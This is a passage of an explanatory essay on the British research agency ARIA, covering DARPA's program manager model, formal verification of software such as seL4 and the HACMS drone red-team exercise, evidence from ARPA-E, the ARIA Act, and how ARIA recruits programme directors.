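# ARIA's programme directors and the Safeguarded AI programme

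## Background: DARPA's program managers and proofs about software

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds research through programme directors. These are scientists and engineers who join for a fixed term and each spend about £50 million on a research programme they design. One of ARIA's first programmes, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It was originally meant to show that powerful AI systems can operate under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA dropped much of that plan in late 2025, and the programme now funds AI-written proofs that security-critical software is correct.

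ARIA modelled the programme director's job on that of program managers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US military. Safeguarded AI's guarantees come from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which people prove theorems about programs and a computer checks the proofs. DARPA's program managers had already used formal verification between 2012 and 2017, in a programme that rebuilt the software of a small drone and a helicopter so that professional hackers could not take them over.

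### The program manager's job

President Eisenhower founded DARPA, then called ARPA, in 1958 after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Outside contractors do the research, and the agency consists largely of the people who choose and oversee it. In what is commonly called the "ARPA model" of research funding, expert managers on short terms choose, steer and stop projects themselves. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who now heads ARIA, was a DARPA program manager from 2011 to 2014. In *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), she reported roughly 100 program managers, thousands of researchers and an annual budget of about $3.5 billion. Her account is enthusiastic, but it describes a manager's daily work concretely.

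Program managers usually serve three to five years, according to the agency's profile on a jobs site, Built In's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)*. The current recruiting page, DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, offers two years with a possible extension to four, and Fisher gives six as the maximum. Managers' ID badges show their leaving date. *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016) credits much of the agency's success to this turnover, which one office director estimates at about a quarter of staff a year. It argues that managers work with more urgency when they will leave soon, and have no time to build up personal power. It also sees a benefit in losing institutional memory, because long-serving staff tend to cite old failures as proof that something is impossible. Stealth aircraft, for example, were not feasible until new radar-absorbent materials and computerised flight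 controls arrived.

A new manager comes with an idea and spends the first months turning it into a pitch. Many work through the Heilmeier Catechism, a set of questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. They explain without jargon what they are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in their approach and who cares. They also set out the risks, cost and timetable, and the mid-term and final "exams" that will show success. The manager then has thirty minutes to present the case to the Tech Council, which consists of the heads of the technical offices and the agency's leaders, and thirty more to answer questions. Program managers have great freedom over what to propose, but they cannot commit tens of millions of dollars alone. The director and deputy director make the final decision. DARPA leaves it to them to avoid the lowest-common-denominator choices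 that committees sometimes make when they vote.

After approval, the manager publishes a call setting out the programme's goals and how the teams should work together, picks teams from the proposals, and supervises them through site visits, meetings and reports. Fisher describes looking for links between teams that the teams had missed, groups short of resources, and once-promising approaches that were no longer worth funding. The agency can stop work that misses milestones set at the start. DARPA ended work on ALASA, a cheap satellite launcher, in 2015 after tests showed that its fuel was dangerously volatile; commercial rockets were also getting cheaper. Failure need not count against the manager. Chris Schulz won the agency's program manager of the year award for 2011 although both test flights of his hypersonic glider had ended after about nine of a planned thirty minutes.

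With a peer-reviewed grant, by contrast, researchers propose their own questions, specialists in their field judge the proposals, and the funder supports the best-rated ones and mostly leaves the winners to get on with the work. Carson, Zivin and Shrader (2023) note that critics often find such agencies too conservative, and that the way they use peer review is one explanation. DARPA's managers also consult experts, and a panel of government specialists helps them judge proposals against published criteria. But a DARPA manager, unlike a grant reviewer, depends on the chosen teams for the success of their own programme. The agency can also overrule its advisers. In one case, advisers called an engineer's promise of a fivefold improvement in vehicle armour crazy and thought twofold was the likely limit, but DARPA funded the work and got a tenfold improvement. DARPA chose this example itself,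 and one success against expert advice doesn't show how often such bets fail.

### What a proof about software covers

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and looking at the results. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Larger systems are even harder to test because their behaviour also depends on what happened earlier and in what order. In *Formal CHERI* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2022), Cambridge security researchers list test-and-debug development among the root causes of security holes because it reaches only a tiny fraction of the paths a program can take.

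A proof covers all cases at once, as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers. A proof about software needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the items in the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

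The usual building block of the proof is the Hoare triple, written {P} S {Q}. It means that if condition P holds before the piece of code S runs, condition Q holds when S finishes. For instance, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is a valid triple. If {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} both hold, then {P} S₁; S₂ {Q} also holds, so proofs about single statements can be combined into a proof about a whole program. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker can be small and simple enough for experts to inspect, in which case nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

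The best-known piece of software with such a proof is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, an executable design that fixes the data structures and algorithms, and the C code itself. One description "refines" another if the second permits everything the first can do. The team proved that the design refines the specification and that the C code refines the design, so the C code refines the specification. The proof holds whatever user programs do, even if they attack the kernel. Under its assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop, and is not vulnerable to buffer overflows, a common attack that writes past the end of a block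 of memory. Tests and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code. Verification found another 144, mostly slips such as typing errors, though many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Such a proof leaves out, among other things, errors in the specification. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their kernel has exactly the bugs of its specification. They answer that the specification is a third of the length of the code and uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it faster, and that whole classes of bug are gone. That seems right for a kernel, but it is less reassuring for a system whose desired behaviour nobody can specify so neatly.

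The proof also depends on its assumptions. The triple above holds for whole numbers but not for 32-bit machine integers, which can wrap round from the largest value to a negative one. For seL4, the team assumed in 2009 that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly language were correct. They later checked the compiled program too, so they no longer had to assume the compiler was correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that none of their models represents time, so the confidentiality proof has very little bearing on secrets that leak through how long an operation takes.

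The assumptions behind a proof are sometimes wrong in practice. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no case where the verified core compiled code wrongly.

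Some formal methods take less effort but give weaker results. At Facebook, a tool called Infer checks each code change in under ten minutes, but it rules out only two kinds of error. Full proofs of correctness require specialists and work only for programs of up to roughly 100,000 lines. DARPA's test case used methods from both ends of this range.

### HACMS: a drone, a helicopter and a red team

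When Fisher proposed the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), the common view was that formal methods worked only on toy problems. DARPA thought the idea had some chance because seL4 and CompCert already existed. The programme cost $80 million over four and a half years. Fisher designed it, selected the researchers and ran the first half before her term ended. Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*, an announcement by one of the contractors, names John Launchbury and Raymond Richards as the programme's other managers.

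Fisher paired an open-source quadcopter, which every team could work on, with the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter of about two tonnes that flies itself or carries up to two pilots. Only Boeing's people had access to the helicopter. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. A red team, a group hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, examined the vehicles at the start and again at the end of each of three 18-month phases. These assessments served as the repeated "exams" on Heilmeier's list, and the red team gained nothing if the vehicles passed.

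In the first security test, the red team had six weeks, the documents and the source code. They learned to take over the quadcopter in mid-flight. They made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and flew it themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that they compromised the helicopter within an hour.

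In the first phase the researchers gave the quadcopter about 80,000 lines of new code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a language built so that its programs cannot misuse memory. They also proved some properties of the whole system, including that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or not properly authenticated. After another six weeks with full access to the design, the red team had not found a way to break in by radio.

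The second phase was a harder test. Real vehicles carry software that nobody will ever rewrite, so the researchers put ordinary camera software, running on Linux, in one partition of the mission computer and the critical code in another, with seL4 between them. They then gave the red team administrator rights inside the camera partition. In one test, the red team attacked from there with everything they had while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, compares the method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes, because engineers can protect an existing system without rebuilding all of it. The team later repeated the attack on Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots aboard, and it failed again. Fisher dates that flight to 2017, while DARPA's *Revolutionizing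 Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) puts the HACMS demonstration in 2016.

Much of the software on both aircraft had no full proof behind it. The table follows the description by Cofer and colleagues.

| Part | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, mission computer | seL4, verified | seL4, verified |
| Operating system, flight computer | eChronos, verified | VxWorks, a commercial product, unverified |
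| Flight control | All functions rewritten in Ivory | Outer control loops and input/output rewritten in Ivory |
| Camera software | Unverified, confined to its partition | Unverified, confined to its partition |
| Tool that assembled the final software | Mostly unverified | Mostly unverified |

Ivory guarantees that code handles memory safely, which is much less than a proof that the code flies the aircraft correctly. Engineers proved that a few modules behave correctly, such as the one that keeps Little Bird inside a permitted area. The system-wide proofs assumed that each component met its own contract, which engineers could establish by means other than proof, including ordinary tests. The 2009 proof applied to the seL4 kernel on ARM processors, and the version for x86 processors had no proof at the time. Little Bird's original mission computer was an x86 machine, so the proof may not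 have covered the exact kernel that flew.

The researchers had also excluded radio jamming from the start, since no software can prevent it. They excluded physical attacks at first too, but the last phase added a malicious maintenance device and a tampered camera, and the helicopter withstood both. An attacker with a legitimate user's credentials could still do anything that user could do.

DARPA now describes the result more strongly than the engineers did. In a 2025 account, it described the hackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. That guarantee holds only if the hardware and configuration are correct, and a mostly unverified tool produced the configuration. The red team gave a better summary in its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote. It found that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack" to an extent rare even among hardened systems already in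 service. Skilled attackers with the source code and a foothold on board repeatedly failed to do what they had once done within an hour, which is strong evidence of security even without a complete proof. In 2021 DARPA let anyone at the DEF CON hacking conference try to hack the quadcopter, which safety rules kept on the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they could get into the camera software but no further.

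### What the proof of seL4 cost

The method is rarely used, mostly because it takes so much labour. Nora Ammann, who directs Safeguarded AI at ARIA, wrote in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters, 2026) that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Klein and colleagues' 2014 paper breaks the effort down as follows:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
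| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof that the C code meets the specification | 20.5 (including 9 on general tools) |
| Proof for a faster way of passing messages | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2.0 |

The four proofs add up to 27 person-years, so Ammann's figure appears to count all of them. The 9,300 lines are the whole kernel, 8,700 in C and 600 in assembly. *Proof Statistics*, a page by the Trustworthy Systems team itself, lists 7,500 lines of C as verified in 2009. The original proof took about 20 person-years for those 7,500 lines, or about 370 lines per person per year, and the later work strengthened the guarantees for the same small program. Other totals differ mainly in what they include. Fisher and colleagues count 13 person-years for the kernel and its proof without the tools, while the team's page gives about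 25 for everything up to 2009.

The kernel and its first proof cost $362 a line. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to take only 8 person-years and cost $127 a line, because the tools now existed. For comparison, they cited an industry rule of thumb for high-grade security certification, which they put at $10,000 a line in 2009 and $1,000 in 2014. The proof is cheaper than either figure and gives more assurance, but few companies ever pay for such certification. By a standard cost model, a kernel of this size built in the ordinary way, with no special assurance, would take 4 person-years, and the proof made seL4 nearly six times as expensive as that.

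Kernels are hard to verify. The CompCert compiler took three person-years, partly because a compiler's specification is short (the output must behave like the input) and partly because a compiler splits into stages that can be proved separately. A kernel has a long specification and interdependent parts, which also make changes laborious. The team designed and built one simple new system call in a day and updated the proof in under a week, but a set of larger features required one and a half to two person-years of new proof work.

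Few people could do this work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Software makers also had little reason to hire them, since they seldom pay for the damage their bugs cause and a late product loses its market. Klein wrote in *Proof Engineering* (2016) that verified systems had come to include compilers, file systems and cryptographic code, but that such projects were still too expensive and far from mainstream. In 2025 DARPA still listed the need for expertise and the steep learning curve among the drawbacks. Nearly all of the expense is in finding the proofs, which had always taken people, while a computer checks them mechanically.

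## Britain adapts the model, 2019 to 2023

The idea of a British ARPA entered government with Dominic Cummings, who was Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 until November 2020. Cummings later told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2021) that Johnson visited him at home on the Sunday before becoming prime minister and asked him to come to Downing Street. Cummings said he set four conditions, which Johnson accepted: Johnson had to be serious about Brexit, double the science budget, create "some ARPA-like entity" and back changes to the way Whitehall works.

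The agency took another three and a half years to open. The government announced it in the Queen's Speech of October 2019 and promised it £800 million in the Budget of March 2020, but Brexit and then the pandemic took priority. By Cummings's account, the Treasury also resisted. In the autumn of 2020 its officials argued that the agency didn't need an Act of Parliament and that other public bodies would want the same freedoms if it had them in law. Cummings had left government by the time the bill appeared in March 2021.

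### The case for letting individuals choose

Cummings told the committee that nearly all science funders rely on review panels, which look for papers in prestigious journals and pick cautious ideas. He cited David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist whose work helped to found quantum computing. When Deutsch went back to his early funders, they said that nobody would pay for the same idea today. ARPA worked differently in the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider arrived with a vision of networked personal computers, and the agency spent a few hundred million dollars on it over about 15 years. Robert Taylor got the money for the forerunner of the internet after a chat in the director's office. Cummings concluded that individuals rather than committees should choose what to fund. He thought this freedom mattered more than the size of the budget, and that perhaps two thirds of the projects should fail.

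Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP who liked the idea, asked what would stop a handful of people from giving large sums to cranks. Cummings replied that the agency needed a director with good taste in ideas and people, and that nobody had found an alternative. He conceded that this was a weakness. Veterans of the original ARPA had told him that great funders seem to be rarer than Nobel prizewinners. He thought that if the agency failed, the most likely cause would be a poor choice of leader.

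His examples, which included the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs, were all famous successes. Better data on ordinary managers come from ARPA-E, an agency the US government first funded in 2009 to do for energy what DARPA does for defence. ARPA-E hires its program managers (whom it calls program directors) for three-year terms and lets them choose projects. Outside experts score every full proposal, so researchers can compare the managers' choices with those a scoring panel would have made.

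Goldstein and Kearney (2024) made that comparison in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*. They had the scores of 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, of which managers selected 31%. They also had the results of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, at a cost of $393 million. On average, three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, technical merit, team and management plan. For each programme, they counted the funded proposals and identified the same number of top-ranked proposals. They called a funded project "promoted" if it ranked below that top group. In a programme on batteries for electric cars, for example, managers funded 9 of 74 proposals, so any funded proposal that ranked tenth or lower was promoted. The table gives the results for three ways of ranking.

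| Ranking proposals by | Finished projects that the ranking would have rejected | Rise in the chance of selection per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55% | 19 percentage points |
| Lowest score (no detractors) | 52% | 8 percentage points |
| Highest score (at least one champion) | 47% | 17 percentage points |

If managers had ignored the scores, about 69% of projects would have been promoted. They therefore agreed with the reviewers to some extent, but about half of their choices went against them. Average scores and differences between programmes together explain only 13% of the variation in which projects they picked.

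Among proposals with the same average score, managers tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. One enthusiastic reviewer improved a proposal's chances, and one hostile reviewer did little to reduce them. Excluding proposals with fewer than three reviews makes the result for disagreement statistically insignificant but strengthens the result for a single enthusiastic reviewer. Managers also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even when the average scores were equal. That finding is less certain, because only 2% of reviews used the word and Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, so one could stand out by chance.

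The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term. Of the 165 projects, 45% led to a publication, 42% to a patent application and 32% to market interest, such as private investment or a product. A quarter produced none of these. The main exception was that promoted projects with a strong detractor, as measured by a low minimum score, were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

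These comparisons are imprecise. Projects promoted from a low average score were 3 points ahead on patent applications, with a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so the study could have missed a substantial difference. Goldstein and Kearney also could not observe what the rejected high scorers would have achieved with funding. Their data end only six years after the first projects began, and they expect any effect on the energy system to take decades. Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E. The study does establish that managers used their freedom, and that backing more contested ideas did not obviously worsen early results. It does not settle the main argument for the model, which is that a few very large successes will eventually make up for the failures.

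The same researchers had already studied what managers do after selecting projects. A manager at ARPA-E can end a project, shrink it, or give it more time or money. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that managers changed projects often, especially their timetables, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Among the 165 finished projects in the selection study, the average length grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and the average award from $2.1 million to $2.4 million. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up at a similar size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney take this as evidence that managers can accept risky projects at the start because they limit the losses later. That is plausible, but a cut may also stop a project from recovering.

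Goldstein et al. (2020) compared start-ups that ARPA-E had funded with other clean-technology start-ups. They found the ARPA-E group more innovative, but suggested that it might still lack investment. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, ARPA-E objected that the study had ignored start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored. In *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the National Academies concluded that empowered managers help to create the conditions for success but do not ensure it, and that an agency without them would not necessarily fail.

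In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney proposed three conditions for a field to suit the model. The research should serve a mission. The technology should be at an early stage, where progress is still slow but could speed up sharply. And the field's system of innovation should be inefficient, so that good ideas do not reach users without help. On this view, the model has little to offer a mature technology that companies are already improving, or research that scientists pursue out of curiosity alone.

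### An agency without a customer

DARPA gets its mission from the US Department of Defense, which also buys much of what comes out of the research. In April 2021, Azoulay told MPs examining the ARIA bill that DARPA has, to some extent, one customer, though he expected Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, to call this an oversimplification (Parallel Parliament, 2021). A breakthrough from ARPA-E has to fit into an energy system with many companies and public bodies whose interests differ. ARPA-E had therefore set up a group to help its projects reach the market. Azoulay warned that a good group of this kind needs a certain scale within a certain field.

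Two months earlier, the Commons science committee had been concerned mainly with who the agency's customer would be. Dunton (2021), in *Cummings’s UK ARPA vision is ‘brand in search of a product’*, reports that the committee welcomed the money and the high tolerance of risk, but found it "strange" that ministers still could not explain what the agency was for. It advised them to give the agency a clear client, most likely a government department, and suggested the health department if the agency focused on life sciences, the business department if it focused on clean energy, or the Ministry of Defence. The committee thought £800 million would fund two missions at most, especially as such research might take 10 to 15 years to produce results. It also thought ministers should choose the missions before appointing a director.

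The government rejected this advice. Its policy statement of 19 March 2021, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, said that ministers would not set the agency's research focus and that no single department would be its customer. The agency was meant to try a different way of funding research, whatever the field. Each programme would have its own clearly defined mission, and the agency could form links with several departments. The statement cited similar bodies in Germany and Japan that also had no single customer. The government replied formally to the committee on 26 April. UK Parliament's *A new UK research funding agency* lists letters about that reply that the committee's chair, Greg Clark, and the science minister, Amanda Solloway, exchanged in May.

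Cummings had taken the same position before the committee. When Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, suggested the health department or the NHS as a client, Cummings answered that the department had failed badly at procurement during the pandemic and that the agency should be free to explore problems across all of science. He also opposed a defence focus. People who had worked at ARPA in its early years thought it had become more bureaucratic in the 1970s and had needed contrived reasons to fund work like the internet. His own deliberately vague mission statement was to speed up scientific discovery and gain a strategic advantage for Britain in some fields.

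A customer tells an agency which problems matter and takes up the results. The government expected programme directors to find the problems themselves, but its plan for getting the results used was less developed. Other staff would help to license inventions, invest in companies or spin out new ones, and they would have to do this for every field the agency entered. This is the difficulty of scale that Azoulay described. Programmes whose natural users are public bodies or a regulated industry have to persuade those users one at a time.

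The statement also gave an example of how the agency might work. An engineer applies with an idea for a flying personal transport device. Within weeks she receives £50,000 to spend three months on a fuller proposal. If the proposal succeeds, the agency hires her and gives her £20 million over five years. Her technical director and the chief executive must approve each funding decision, and she can start and stop projects as evidence comes in. Under the statement, the agency's leaders would decide whether to use peer review at all. Ministers expected most programmes to fall short of their aims.

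They also placed the agency outside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body that then distributed about £8 billion a year of public research money. The government conceded that UKRI had expertise and economies of scale, but argued that UKRI's rules did not allow the kind of funding it had in mind. Cummings said that UKRI's chief executive, Ottoline Leyser, agreed that the agency should stay outside. But in her own evidence, according to Research Professional News' *UK Research and Innovation chiefs say new agency must work*, she said it could work effectively inside UKRI only with much more autonomy than UKRI itself had. Carol Monaghan, a Scottish National Party MP, asked why the government did not instead repair the main system, which spends far more. Cummings answered that the government should do both and that he had spent more time on the main system.

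### The ARIA Act

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* became law on 24 February 2022. It allows ARIA to conduct research itself or fund others through grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies. The work can take place outside Britain, but ARIA must consider how its work could benefit the country through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life.

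Section 3 lets ARIA "give particular weight" to research with large potential benefits and "a high risk of failure", but nothing obliges ARIA to take such risks. The government normally expects large programmes to fix their objectives and forecast their economic benefits in advance. It argued in the policy statement that this suits transformational research badly, and section 3 gives ARIA a legal basis for spending that would look reckless under the usual tests.

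**Protection from closure.** Ministers can dissolve ARIA by regulations, but not until 24 February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. They must then consult the agency and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. However, a future Parliament could repeal the Act at any time. Section 4 also allows the minister to fund ARIA but does not require it, so a hostile government could leave the agency in existence with very little to spend.

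**Ministers and projects.** The Act gives ministers no general power to choose or veto research, but section 5 lets them give ARIA binding directions if they consider it "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". The reason given in the policy statement was that ARIA might produce technologies of interest to hostile parties. The power is broad because the minister judges what is expedient.

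Ministers have more influence through appointments and money. They appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive members, and can dismiss them on any grounds they consider appropriate. Non-executives must form a majority of the board. Ministers chose the first chief executive. The chair appoints later ones, and ministers can refuse consent only for reasons of national security. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each. Ministers can also attach conditions to their grants to ARIA and demand information, and they must approve staff pay. Graham Stringer, a Labour MP on the science committee, thought the bill gave scientists less freedom than a university department would. Cummings agreed that it contained too many restrictions. He had wanted a director and no more than four trustees, independent of the rest of government.

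Under freedom of information law, most public bodies in Britain must answer requests for the information they hold. The law lists many of those bodies by name, and Parliament left ARIA off the list. Ministers said that requests would burden ARIA, which would be small and have little administrative capacity, and that it would publish information about its work voluntarily.

Opponents of the exemption, including the Campaign for Freedom of Information, answered that DARPA is subject to the US Freedom of Information Act and still does its work. The agency's small size is a weak argument for the exemption, because parish councils with a single part-time clerk have to answer requests. Voluntary publication is no substitute for the right to ask, because the agency decides what to publish, and it has an interest in controlling how people hear about failures when it expects most of its programmes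 to fail.

ARIA still faces other forms of scrutiny. It must publish accounts, which the Comptroller and Auditor General examines every year, and an annual report, which ministers put before Parliament. The parliamentary ombudsman can investigate complaints about it, and its papers count as public records. These checks mostly come after the event, and none lets an outsider ask why a programme director funded one team and not another. MPs can ask, but they do so infrequently. At a hearing in September 2025, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said this was the committee's first opportunity to hear from ARIA about its work (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

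Procurement regulations usually require public bodies to buy goods and services through competitions. The 2022 Act exempted ARIA by removing it from the regulations' definition of a "contracting authority". Ministers wanted programme directors to reach suppliers quickly, such as makers of new scientific equipment. Cummings made a broader argument from the pandemic, saying that in early 2020 no part of the British state could make rapid decisions on science funding, and that the buying system "completely fell over" when the crisis came.

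Monaghan argued instead that the pandemic had shown the need for checks on public spending, and asked how ARIA would keep money from going to people with connections. Cummings replied that slow procedures do not prevent favouritism. He said that General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project largely on handshake agreements, and that Congress found no corruption when it went through the accounts after the war. In his view, the elaborate buying rules that the Pentagon introduced in the 1960s had produced far more corruption. Monaghan pointed out that the Manhattan Project had a specific target, which ARIA would not. Her objection has some force, because a test shows whether a bomb works, whereas an outsider may wait years to learn whether an ARIA grant was a bad bet or a favour. Since neither competitive tendering rules nor freedom of information applies to ARIA, protection against favouritism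 depends mostly on its own rules and on the auditors.

### The first leaders and the budget

The search for a chief executive began on 1 June 2021, while the bill was still before Parliament. The UK government's *Government launches search for new research agency leadership* names the selection panel, which included Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA. When the Act passed in February 2022, the law firm Marks & Clerk's *UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gets the green light* noted that the government had just secured DARPA's deputy director for the job. The deputy director, Highnam, never took up the post.

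In July 2022 the government instead chose Ilan Gur, a former program manager at ARPA-E who had then founded an organisation that helps scientists start companies. ARPA-E is the ARPA agency whose position is most like ARIA's, with many possible users for its results and no single buyer. The government appointed Matt Clifford, an investor in technology start-ups, as chair. ARIA legally came into existence on 25 January 2023, according to the notes on the Act's commencement from UK Parliament (2022).

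The founding budget was £800 million. Marks & Clerk describe it as money for the first four years, while Research Professional News' *Government told to clearly identify the need* reports that it covers five, with £50 million awarded in November 2020. That is £160 million to £200 million a year, or about 2% of what UKRI was spending in 2021. DARPA's annual budget is more than ten times ARIA's. Safeguarded AI's £59 million is about 7% of the founding budget. Cummings thought £800 million was enough to start with, and imagined the agency might one day spend £3 billion to £5 billion a year if it took on large missions.

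ARIA's first sponsor was the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. The government broke up that department in February 2023, two weeks after ARIA opened, and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took over as sponsor.

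## Programme directors: how they are chosen, how long they serve and what they decide

The government's 2021 policy statement left it to programme directors to find the problems worth working on, so ARIA's first important decision was whom to hire. ARIA has opened three recruitment rounds since 2023.

### Three rounds of recruitment

Brightwell reports in *Thinking allowed* that one of Gur's colleagues prepared for the first search, in 2023, by interviewing about 60 "modern innovation leaders" about what the job would need. ARIA then asked candidates how they would spend £50 million on a research programme to change the future of the UK. Gur hoped the question would attract people who would leave a good career for three to five years. He wanted people who were creative and adaptable, and who could bring others along and turn a vision into action. He was wary of copying DARPA too closely,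 because he thought people who wanted ARIA to resemble it usually had "the myths of Darpa" in mind.

Eight directors started in October 2023, according to the encyclopaedia article *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. Gur later told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the call was "way oversubscribed" (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). Several directors moved into a field next to their own. Jenny Read, a neuroscientist who studied vision, took on the design of robot bodies. Gemma Bale, a biomedical physicist who monitors the brain with light, took on climate measurement with Sarah Bohndiek. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who went on to design Safeguarded AI, had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked as a software engineer at Twitter, according to his ARIA profile. Coe, writing on the higher education site Wonkhe, found ARIA's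 start-up language unlike that of any other research funder and was relieved that its appointees had solid records in both research and business.

ARIA's *New PDs wanted* (2024) opened the second round that September and invited candidates to work within the agency's existing opportunity spaces or create new ones. An opportunity space is a broad area of research within which directors build programmes. ARIA had already held events across Britain and in Boston, San Francisco, Copenhagen and Geneva. More than 300 people applied within a few weeks, and eight started in April 2025. ARIA's *How we found our new Programme Directors* (2025) describes the search. Ivan Jayapurna, for example, came from the University of California after attending the San Francisco event, and had kept hearing from both universities and industry that big ideas were too risky.

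For this round ARIA added a criterion it called "value perception", the ability to connect a technical idea with its uses and foresee what might stop people from adopting it. Muji Ahmedi, who works on ARIA's operations, said staff had repeatedly seen this quality in the directors they hired in 2023. But those directors had been in post for only about a year and had not finished any programmes. ARIA therefore based the criterion on people it had already hired, before it could know whether such people succeed.

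The third round opened in the summer of 2026. Fisher, who succeeded Gur as chief executive that February, set deadlines of 7 and 28 September, online interviews in October and November, and a day for finalists on 10 December. The new directors will start in May 2027. ARIA changed several of its requirements:

| | 2024 advert | 2026 advert |
|---|---|---|
| Where a programme can sit | Existing or new opportunity space | Existing opportunity space |
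| Experience beyond academic research | Some work outside academia | Work outside academia, or engagement with industry and translational research |
| Artificial intelligence | No specific requirement | Judgement about where AI could remove bottlenecks in a technical field |
| Working time | Full time | Full time, or 80% for exceptional candidates |

ARIA already asked for experience outside universities in 2024, but the 2026 wording is slightly looser. An academic who has worked closely with companies, or on moving discoveries into use, can now qualify without having left the university. ARIA now also asks for judgement about AI. It wants directors to design programmes that exploit rapid progress in AI and test whether AI removes the bottleneck, which is a useful safeguard against programmes that assume it will.

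The restriction to existing opportunity spaces matters more. It lets ARIA build on the communities and knowledge that earlier directors leave behind, but it removes the freedom to define a new field, which had helped ARIA recruit. Gur told MPs that Nathan Wolfe, a virologist who moved from Stanford for the 2025 intake, could think of no other agency that would let him shape his idea of engineering how living things use energy. Ryan Olf was leading the programme in that area by March 2026. A candidate with an equally unusual idea in 2026 would have to fit it into a field that somebody else had defined. The rule is somewhat flexible, since ARIA still invites applications from people unsure where their idea belongs, especially if they can explain why ARIA is the right place for it.

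### From application to offer

Candidates fill in a short form and send a CV. In the 2024 round, ARIA told applicants that those who passed the first sift would have a brief call with the hiring team, then an interview with two ARIA staff about their background and vision. Interviewers asked for a scientific idea that the candidate believed but that might sound irrational to others. They also asked candidates to push their plan to a version they would be embarrassed to say out loud.

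In the next interview, a member of ARIA's staff and an outside expert in the candidate's field tested technical knowledge by setting a task and asking about research methods and the main obstacles to progress. Katherine Fletcher worried about money going to cranks. This interview is the main protection against that, because a confident generalist could do well in the earlier conversation but would find it harder to persuade a specialist.

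Finalists then spent a day at ARIA with the existing directors, the executive team and some board members. Each gave a short talk proposing a new solution to a problem in society. One candidate asked how machines could match the endurance of birds in unpowered flight. Another wanted to apply lessons from colonies of ants, bees, wasps and termites to human health. The talks did not commit anyone to a programme. ARIA wanted a group whose members would challenge one another, and the talks and group exercises showed it how candidates responded to each other's ideas. The day probably favours people who are quick and persuasive in company. A director needs those skills to build a community of researchers, but they don't help much with noticing that a project is going wrong.

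At most two people can run a programme together, as Bale and Bohndiek did. Each must apply separately and meet the standard alone, which prevents a strong candidate from bringing in a weak partner. ARIA can also pair candidates who applied independently if their ideas fit together, and it decides on any pairing before making offers.

### Terms and pay

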